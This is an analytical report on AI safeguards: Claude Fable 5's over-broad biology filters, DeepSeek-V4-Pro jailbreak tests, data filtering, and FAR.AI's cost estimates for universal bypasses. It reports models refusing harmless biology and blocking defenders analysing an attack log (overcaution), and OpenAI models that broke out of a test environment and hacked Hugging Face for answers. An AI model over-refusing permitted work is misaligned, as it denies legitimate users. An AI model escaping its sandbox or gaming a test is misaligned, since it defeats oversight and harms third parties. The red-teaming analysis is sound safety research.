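Chemistry is in one way easier to filter than software security, because few legitimate users need a complete procedure for making a weapon. Defending software depends on finding flaws, so every blocked request may leave a flaw unrepaired. In chemistry, developers can more safely block questions that only come close to a weapon procedure. Some of those questions come from students and researchers, and the next section covers what happened when Fable 5's biology and chemistry filters blocked too many of them.

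### The framework since July

Anthropic opened a bug bounty for bypasses of Fable's cyber safeguards and asked for comments on the draft. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had since proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades a bypass by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

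Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body for AI safety without government oversight, and they hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. CNAS wanted CAISI and the NSA to rate bypasses, and in June Anthropic itself called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all leading developers. A rating from an industry body might persuade officials to wait, but it would not bind them. The Commerce Department could still reimpose controls on Fable over a bypass that the companies had rated as low.

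## Claude Fable 5's biology and chemistry filters: the cost of blocking too much

Claude Fable 5's filters restricted biologists and chemists much more than programmers, who had to put up with the safety margin around the cybersecurity filter. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, its classifiers blocked most biology and chemistry requests, including school-level biology questions. Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August and later gave some vetted scientists access to the model's full biological abilities.

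### The launch design

Fable 5 passed these requests to a less capable model, as it did with risky cybersecurity requests, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described on release day. The fallback was Claude Opus 4.8 at first, and by August it was Opus 5 for biology.

Anthropic's earlier filters covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it made the block much broader because well-funded attackers might want help with dangerous research and because the newest models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that Fable outperformed experts on some very complex biological tasks, and that the company's tests showed the model could give a malicious user significant uplift.

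A narrower filter would have had to separate dangerous biology from medicine, which often uses the same methods. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. It chose to block almost all biology instead, so that people in other fields could start using the model.

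That choice makes sense if the uplift is as large as Anthropic believes, but outsiders have had little chance to check. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic gave third parties a nearly final version of the model to study several other risks but had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks.

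The filter blocked many harmless questions. Anthropic said the August revision would help with tasks such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology for a course. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task, and quotes a joke that Fable still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Fable also declined some basic questions about molecules in tests by Wang and colleagues.

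Researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic had promoted Fable for drug discovery, one of the subjects the filter blocked. The company said that more than 95% of early sessions involved no rerouting. That average included many users who never ask about biology, so a biologist might still have triggered the filter in nearly every session.

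For a student, a fallback to Opus is much better than a refusal, because Opus can usually answer the question. But a fallback is weaker protection than a refusal. In the same tests by Wang and colleagues, Opus 5 refused far fewer requests about chemical-warfare agents than Fable did. The design therefore relies on Opus having adequate safeguards and being less useful to an attacker than Fable.

### The August revision

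Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new examples and released the new version on 7 August. Because of the recall, the public had used Fable with the original filter for only about six weeks.

Anthropic reported that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing across its products. That figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would be nearly equivalent if almost all the original blocks were mistakes, which is plausible for a filter that stopped almost every biology question.

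Neither description gives the number of blocks before or after the change. An 85% reduction would leave 135 of every 1,000 biology questions blocked if the old filter had stopped 900 of them, but only 30 if it had stopped 200.

The revision mainly helped patients, students and doctors doing clinical tasks. Fable still passed dual-use requests to Opus 5, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model still unusable for professional biology research or drug development. The filters also blocked some harmless questions close to these subjects, because the revision had reduced the safety margin but not removed it.

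Chemists seem to have gained little from the August announcement. It covers only biology, and two of the subjects it left restricted, toxicology and molecular design, overlap heavily with chemistry. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers worldwide, but biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus-class models. Ordinary chemistry questions that are also medical may now get through more often, but Anthropic gave no figure for chemistry.

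Anthropic also gave no figure for how many harmful requests the new filter misses. It says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. Anthropic had published attack results for its earlier weapons classifiers. Similar results for the old and new biology filters would show whether blocking fewer harmless requests also meant letting more harmful ones through.

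### What an 85% reduction can hide

If a developer raises the score at which a classifier blocks requests and changes nothing else, more harmless and more harmful requests get through. To reduce one error without increasing the other, the classifier has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests form one centred on d, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of t,

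share of harmless requests blocked = 1 − Φ(t)

share of harmful requests missed = Φ(t − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A larger d means that the classifier separates the groups more clearly.

The first row of the table shows a very strict filter that blocks half of all harmless requests. In each of the other rows, the developer has cut those false positives by 85%.

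| Filter | Separation (d) | Threshold (t) | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Only the threshold moves | 2 | 1.44 | 7.5% | 29% |
| Better rules as well | 3 | 1.44 | 7.5% | 6% |
| Much better rules as well | 3.44 | 1.44 | 7.5% | 2% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the 85% figure isn't enough to tell whether Fable became less safe. The same reduction could leave the share of missed requests unchanged or multiply it by more than ten. Anthropic describes both kinds of change. It shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end in its diagram, and says in the caption that the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. How much each change contributed to the reduction is unknown.

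A developer can also reduce the number of blocks by changing its policy on what to allow. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its programming tool, Claude Code. Part of that drop came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Under the old policy, the filter had been right to block many of the requests that now get through. The new policy may well be better, but the drop it caused doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate.

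### When the blocked user is a defender

Most false positives delay someone by a few minutes. They could do much more harm when the person is responding to an outbreak or a cyberattack, and news reports describe one case of each.

The first involves the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The outbreak is well documented, and CDC (2026) marked the end of its response at a press briefing on 24 June. There is much less evidence for the block. The Next Web mentions it in one sentence of an article that draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, and doesn't describe the requests or say how long the researchers were delayed.

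The article doesn't specify the model either, but it probably wasn't Fable 5, because the recall left the CDC only about four days to use it before the response ended. Earlier Claude models had similar problems. In the forum post *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell describes asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The system paused the chat and offered to continue with the older Sonnet 4. If the CDC report is accurate, it probably reflects a problem with Claude's biology filters in general.

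The second case is much better documented. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered in July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI to work out what had happened.

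The team first tried using leading models through their developers' commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the team's own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

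Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, confirmed the story in an interview with Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive. Delangue said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged during an attack. Hugging Face didn't name the models that had failed, so outsiders can't repeat the requests. SC Media also quotes a security specialist at Suzu Labs who still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attacks.

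According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, OpenAI disclosed the following week that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. The models had broken out of the test environment and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers. OpenAI had weakened their cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so the defenders faced stricter filters than the attacking models did.

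David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform easily. That argument is strong for reading the log of a past attack but weaker for writing a new exploit, where an attacker may gain far more from a better model than from GLM-5.2. Hugging Face was more cautious, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. It advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Its business depends on open models, which may have influenced this advice, but running a model locally also keeps credentials private, which would matter even if the filters had worked perfectly.

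### Using information about the person

Better rules can help the student who asks about symptoms, because that question differs from a request for help with a weapon. They help much less with research-level questions, where a CDC virologist and an impostor can send the same words. To tell them apart, the developer has to know something about the person asking.

Suppose 10,000 people ask the same advanced question and ten of them mean harm. Blocking the question stops all ten but also blocks 9,990 legitimate users. Now suppose the developer checks who people are and approves 8,000 of the legitimate users and, by mistake, one of the harmful ones. The check blocks about 20% of legitimate users and stops nine of the ten harmful ones. Without the check, the developer could not tell the identical requests apart, and approving 80% of them at random would let through about eight of the ten harmful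 users.

Anthropic has had such exemptions since at least May 2025, when it described vetting some users by hand, checking that their organisations were legitimate, complied with its policies and had good information security. For its newest models, it developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and enrolled the first participants in August 2026. Members get Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. The safeguards for other subjects remain in place. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply for access to the newest version, released in November.

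Scientists outside the programme still depend on Opus models, which are improving quickly. On Anthropic's protein-design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards, above Mythos 5.1's 79.1%. Falling back to a weaker model protects the public only while that model is clearly less dangerous, so Opus increasingly needs strict biology filters too. The verification programme already covers Opus and Sonnet models and gives its members looser biology safeguards.

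Vetting can confirm who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* goes somewhat further by requiring a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Such vetting should stop most novices, who have no laboratory to vouch for them. It is less reliable against the state weapons programmes that Anthropic also worries about, because a government can provide a real institute, real employees and a plausible project.

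McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases in which users hid who they were by getting around regional restrictions and disguising the purpose of their research. Anthropic caught them, which suggests that monitoring should continue after vetting.

Monitoring creates a privacy problem because the company has to keep the data it may need to review. By default, Anthropic stores all Mythos traffic for 30 days. A drug company may not want an outside firm to hold data on its unpublished molecules for even one day. To address this, Anthropic began phasing in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in autumn 2026. The data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, where automated checks examine it, and by default the customer handles any human review. This works well for a large company with an independent security team, but in a small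 laboratory the person reviewing a warning might be the one who caused it.

Approved accounts are also more valuable to steal. If thieves took over one in 1,000 of the 8,000 accounts in the example each year, they would control eight, nearly as many as the nine harmful users the check kept out. Most thieves probably wouldn't want the accounts for weapons work, but they could sell them to someone who did. Anthropic was already paying outside firms in 2025 to watch black markets for leaked credentials. A developer could also require a physical security key at each login and limit each account to the subjects its owner works on.

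The hardest objection to answer concerns people who never get an account. *Mythos the rise of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to reserving advanced biology for companies that can pay for it, and mentions therapies for rare diseases as work that others could do. OpenAI requires its applicants to belong to an organisation. Anthropic's equivalent programme for security work appears easier to enter, since the company's *Real time cyber safeguards* says it is open to people with ordinary paid subscriptions, including individual ones. Stricter entry for biology is defensible because a mistake could kill many people, but it excludes retired scientists, independent researchers and new companies without a track record.

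Access can also depend on nationality. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of American organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others in the US and abroad. The CDC would pass almost any check, but a health ministry in a country where an outbreak has just begun might need the same help more urgently and be unable to get it in time. Developers could reduce the risk of such delays by approving public health agencies in advance and letting established institutions vouch for independent colleagues.

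## DeepSeek-V4-Pro: safeguards on a model anyone can download

Fable's filters and fallbacks and Anthropic's vetting of scientists all depend on Anthropic controlling access to the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave up that control over DeepSeek-V4-Pro in spring 2026 by publishing the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model like this. In May, FAR.AI reported that simple attacks had got past V4-Pro's refusals almost every time.

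### What changes when the weights are public

When the gardener in the first section asks a hosted chatbot about storing a pesticide, the company can apply refusal training, classifiers and account review. If the gardener runs a downloaded model, only the refusal training comes with it. Whoever runs the model decides whether to add a classifier. The developer never sees the conversation and has no account to review or ban.

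Their size makes these models somewhat harder to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a recent open-weight model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Few people own a computer that can run such a model, but anyone can rent one or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. A host can add its own filters, but a user who finds them too strict can switch to another host.

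Refusal training is also much easier to remove from a downloaded model. Developers add it late, through fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to reverse it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo earlier methods for making safeguards resistant to tampering. One explanation is that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact. A business can even weaken the refusals by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents.

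Finally, nobody can take back downloaded copies of a model. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. DeepSeek could do the same only on its own service, where it began phasing out V4-Pro in September and redirecting requests to a newer model, V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). Copies of V4-Pro on other people's computers still work as they did in the spring, with the same weaknesses.

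### FAR.AI's evaluation

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked V4-Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorist activities. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three attacks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject.

The most successful attack worked every time and took about 15 minutes of effort. Somebody had posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. The other two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time, equivalent to one failure in 250 attempts.

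FAR.AI attributes these results to "low-skill attackers", a term that describes the attacks rather than the testers, who were specialists. The attacks required only access to DeepSeek's paid API, not machine learning expertise or a copy of the model. But a beginner might have taken much longer to develop the two new attacks. The label fits the public attack better, because a beginner only had to find and copy it.

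Some bypasses make a model's answers worse, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, but Struppek and colleagues report that V4-Pro kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and programming while under attack. They also report that its answers to the dangerous requests were highly detailed, but they don't mention having experts check whether those answers would work.

The perfect score on direct requests also calls for some caution. In tests by Wang and colleagues, V4 Flash, another model in the same series, refused almost none of the requests about explosives and chemical-warfare agents. The different results could reflect the type of request as well as the model. Wang's team simply asked how to make a molecule, and a model may refuse an openly malicious question while answering a plain technical one.

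FAR.AI ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own service, although it presents the results as a warning about open-weight releases. On that service, DeepSeek could have put classifiers around the model, watched for suspicious accounts and blocked a technique that was already public. Either it had no such protection or the protection didn't work. Someone with the weights wouldn't need these attacks, since they could retrain the model to stop refusing. The test is therefore better evidence about DeepSeek's refusal training and hosted service than about the extra risk from publishing the weights.

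Weak refusals aren't unique to DeepSeek, since OpenAI's open-weight models did about as badly in NBC's tests. But hosted models can do far better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a later FAR.AI comparison, found no universal bypass of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000.

DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly to the evaluation. Dyos (2025) reported that the company also did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about similar problems with an earlier model. DeepSeek could block the public technique on its own service, but it cannot fix the copies that people run themselves.

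### How much capability lies behind the refusals

A success rate near 100% means V4-Pro's refusals offer little protection against someone who tries to get past them. It doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do. A very capable model that fails 1% of safety tests could be much more dangerous than a small, outdated model that fails all of them but whose chemistry answers are too poor to help anyone.

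The best public evidence about V4-Pro's abilities comes from general tests. CAISI evaluated the model in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. The gap was much smaller in science than in hacking.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Expert-level science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
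| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI estimated V4-Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. It did worse on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model sometimes refused the short tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by repeating the request a few times.

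These tests don't cover weapons, and a high score on science questions doesn't mean a model can guide somebody through dangerous laboratory work. The risk is still worth taking seriously, because CAISI found V4-Pro's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had at first flagged internally as high-risk in biology. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model older than both, scored 38.6% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, as eWeek reported, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%.

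However, answering written virology questions is easier than doing virology in a lab. Only an uplift trial, not FAR.AI's success rates, could show whether an unrestricted V4-Pro helps novices more than a search engine does.

### Keeping hazardous material out of training

A developer who can't rely on refusals can try to limit the dangerous information a model learns. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by removing hazardous biology from a model's training text. If the model never learns the material, bypassing its safeguards can't expose hidden knowledge of it.

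The filter worked in two stages, much like the filters companies use on live conversations. A quick search passed any document with fewer than two words associated with biological threats, about 92% of the main training text. A small classifier then read the rest to separate hazardous documents from ordinary biology. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged. In another version, they used the classifier during the final part of training to keep documents it labeled harmless, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%.

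The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to threats but not dangerous in itself. A model can do well on such tests without knowing the subject. On the original question set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, without comparing them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

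They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. A state weapons programme could afford far more computing power and could also choose better training material.

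The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous material. The two methods failed in different situations.

| Situation | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Works | Works |
| Further training on hazardous text | Largely works | Fails much sooner |
| Further training on harmless text | Works | Fails quickly |
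| The user supplies a document containing the answer | Fails | Largely works |
| Further training and a supplied document | Fails | Fails |

Using the two methods together gave better protection than either alone, as defence in depth would predict. But no combination withstood someone who retrained the model and also gave it the relevant documents, which anyone with the weights can do.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors and added the results to the training text. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology taught them the vocabulary and helped them guess.

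### Moonshot's test with hacking

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, applied a similar idea to a much larger model in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

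In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how Moonshot reached that decision. During training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Moonshot removed both.

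Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the material. Each model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, which all come from Moonshot's own test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
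| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The unfiltered version scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3. Removing the material lowered its score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that lead, but doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. The released model could still exploit most of the flaws within the three attempts allowed, and an attacker could try more times.

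The modest effect doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues. They removed material before training their models, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training. The starting model had probably already learned a good deal about security. Hacking also depends heavily on programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept, while the biology questions tested specific facts that a model is unlikely to work out.

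The removal did have one useful effect. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered version would have been better at exploiting flaws than V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that was already available, but the released version was slightly worse than V4.1-Flash. If that test were a good guide to real attacks, publishing the weights would have added little to what attackers could already do.

A less reassuring government evaluation, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest network. In June, the US government had considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough for export controls. About five months later, anyone could download a model with similar results on these tests, even though its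 developer had removed hacking material from its training.

Moonshot's principle allows this because it is relative. Maier reports that the company considers K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. As closed models improve, so does the level of capability Moonshot is willing to publish. Anthropic's severity scale has the same weakness, since it rates a bypass as less severe once other models can do the same thing.

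### Where filtering stops

Filtering is most useful for knowledge that is specific, rare and hard to derive, such as a detailed account of making a particular nerve agent. Moonshot's results suggest that it is much less useful for abilities that follow from general skill, and a model for chemists has to keep its general chemistry. Facts relevant to conventional explosives also appear throughout books on mining, military history and accident prevention, so a filter would have to remove a lot of harmless text to have much effect.

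A filtered model can also use information that a user supplies by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search engine. The model's general knowledge may be enough to explain that material. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this provides limited uplift, since a person who can find the document could read it without the model. Their argument holds for a clear set of instructions, but it is less convincing when the sources are scattered or technical, because explaining and combining them is the help that worried GAO.

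This limitation could be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use material and keep that material in a separate database, connected only for trusted users. A vetted toxicologist would get full answers, while a stranger who bypassed the model's refusals would get much less information. An open-weight developer can't enforce this division, because users can connect their own documents.

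Determined users can also restore some of what a filter removed. Wei (2025) questions how robust filtering is in biological models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes Evo 2, whose developers left certain virus sequences out of its training data. Other researchers partly restored the missing ability by training the model further on sequences of that kind. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it. Restoring an ability this way has historically taken time and skill, but AI agents that write code may now reduce both.

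A delay is still worth having if it takes few resources to achieve. Filtering used less than 1% of O'Brien and colleagues' computing, and it deters the casual user, who is unlikely to collect scientific papers and retrain a model. Unlike classifiers and account bans, it also keeps working after the model is downloaded.

### Are open weights worth the risk?

Open weights have large benefits, and some of the research in this field depends on them. Karne could measure how filters fail inside Gemma because Google had published its weights. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study what filtering does. Companies that run a model on their own computers don't have to send private data to a developer, and they can adapt the model to their work. They can also count on the model remaining available, because released weights can't be recalled.

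Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face turned to one when commercial services refused to analyse its attack log. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Open models are also often much cheaper. For short hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, UK AISI estimated an average cost of $0.28 with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5. The low price helps a small hospital examine its software, but it also helps an attacker search for flaws.

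In cybersecurity, the delay between closed and open models gives defenders time to act. UK AISI estimated the delay at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and found in December that it had broadly held. During those months, companies with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This works only if companies use the time, and some old systems are never fixed.

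The same delay helps much less with poisons and explosives, because no software update can protect people from them, so the case for openness is weaker here than in cybersecurity. A developer could publish a model that is excellent at programming and ordinary science but was trained on little detailed weapons material, and few legitimate users would notice the difference.

Developers could also give outsiders more time to test a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which left outsiders less than two weeks to test the model while the company could still withhold the weights. A longer interval would have let UK AISI report its results before the release became permanent. Moonshot did publish a comparison of the model with and without the removed material, and other developers could do the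 same for chemistry and biology. The comparison would be more informative if outsiders ran it and also tried to restore the missing knowledge.

In October, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and limiting the export of tools that use AI to find software flaws. Rules like these might prevent future releases, but they can't remove V4-Pro from the computers of people who already have it.

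## FAR.AI's comparison: what a bypass costs an attacker

FAR.AI used a public attack to get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals in 15 minutes, then compared how hard four leading closed models were to break. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, prices each model by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal bypass. FAR.AI put the price at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal bypass of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

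The time, skill and money needed to bypass a system can be more informative than a success rate, because every system probably fails if someone tries hard enough, but the effort required varies. Almost anyone can use a bypass that takes ten minutes and a web search, but few people can carry out one that takes weeks of specialist work.

### How FAR.AI estimated the price

For the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500.

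FAR.AI tested these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests asked for specific technical information without giving a purpose, and half were openly malicious. FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. Anthropic's bounties were stricter, requiring a universal bypass to work on every question.

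| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Universal bypasses among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are simple averages: FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search by the number of universal bypasses it found. The technical report also gives a fuller estimate, based on an attacker who tests one technique at a time and wants to save money. This attacker tries each technique on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. A technique that passes gets a longer test of 103 requests in total, enough to be fairly sure that it works at least 75% of the time. The expected cost is roughly

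cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N,

where c is the price of one request, s the share of techniques that pass the short test, and N the average number of techniques the attacker tries before finding a universal one. If a request costs $0.05, 10% of techniques pass the short test and one in 100 is universal, the attacker spends about $88. Giving every technique the long test would cost $515. FAR.AI also raises the estimate when the successful techniques are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

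| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives lower numbers. It lists Grok's cheapest domain as cyber, at $24, a figure that again appears to be a simple average. On the fuller estimate, Grok's cheapest domain is chemistry, and bypassing Gemini costs more than $300 in every domain where FAR.AI succeeded. The two estimates rank the models in the same order but the domains differently, so they are poor evidence about which subject is easiest to unlock.

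The $14,000 figure depends on the size of the search. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations work, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. At a rate of 0.3%, finding one would cost about $14,200 on average. FAR.AI therefore reports the same bound wherever it found nothing, including for biology on Grok. At that rate, an attacker with a tenth of the money would still have almost a 10% chance of success.

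### Why biology held up better than explosives

The random search produced no universal bypass for biology on any of the four models, and the expert's choices produced none on Grok 4.5 either. These results are hard to reconcile with the announcement's statement that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested".

One likely reason is that some companies concentrate their outer filters on biology. FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without any bypass and recorded how often the company's service blocked it before the model began to answer. The table averages the results for the technical and the openly malicious requests.

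| Subject of request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Google's filter blocked nearly every biology request but none about explosives, so only later safeguards could stop an answer about explosives. Other safeguards can make up for a filter that blocks little. OpenAI's filter also blocked few of the chemistry and explosives requests, yet no universal bypass worked in those two areas, so GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal training or later filters must have been strong.

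Grading errors may also have contributed. FAR.AI checked its AI grader against human verdicts on 600 responses. The grader rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but it missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. They can't have been quite that even, because the expert's choices produced ten universal bypasses for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, FAR.AI probably undercounted such bypasses. Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros elsewhere, because people checked 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models and found no successful bypass.

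The evidence is somewhat weaker for chemistry and explosives than for the other subjects. Outside experts agreed less about whether the technical requests in these two subjects were clearly harmful, because industry and teaching use much of the same information. But the four models classified all but one of the requests as harmful when FAR.AI asked them to.

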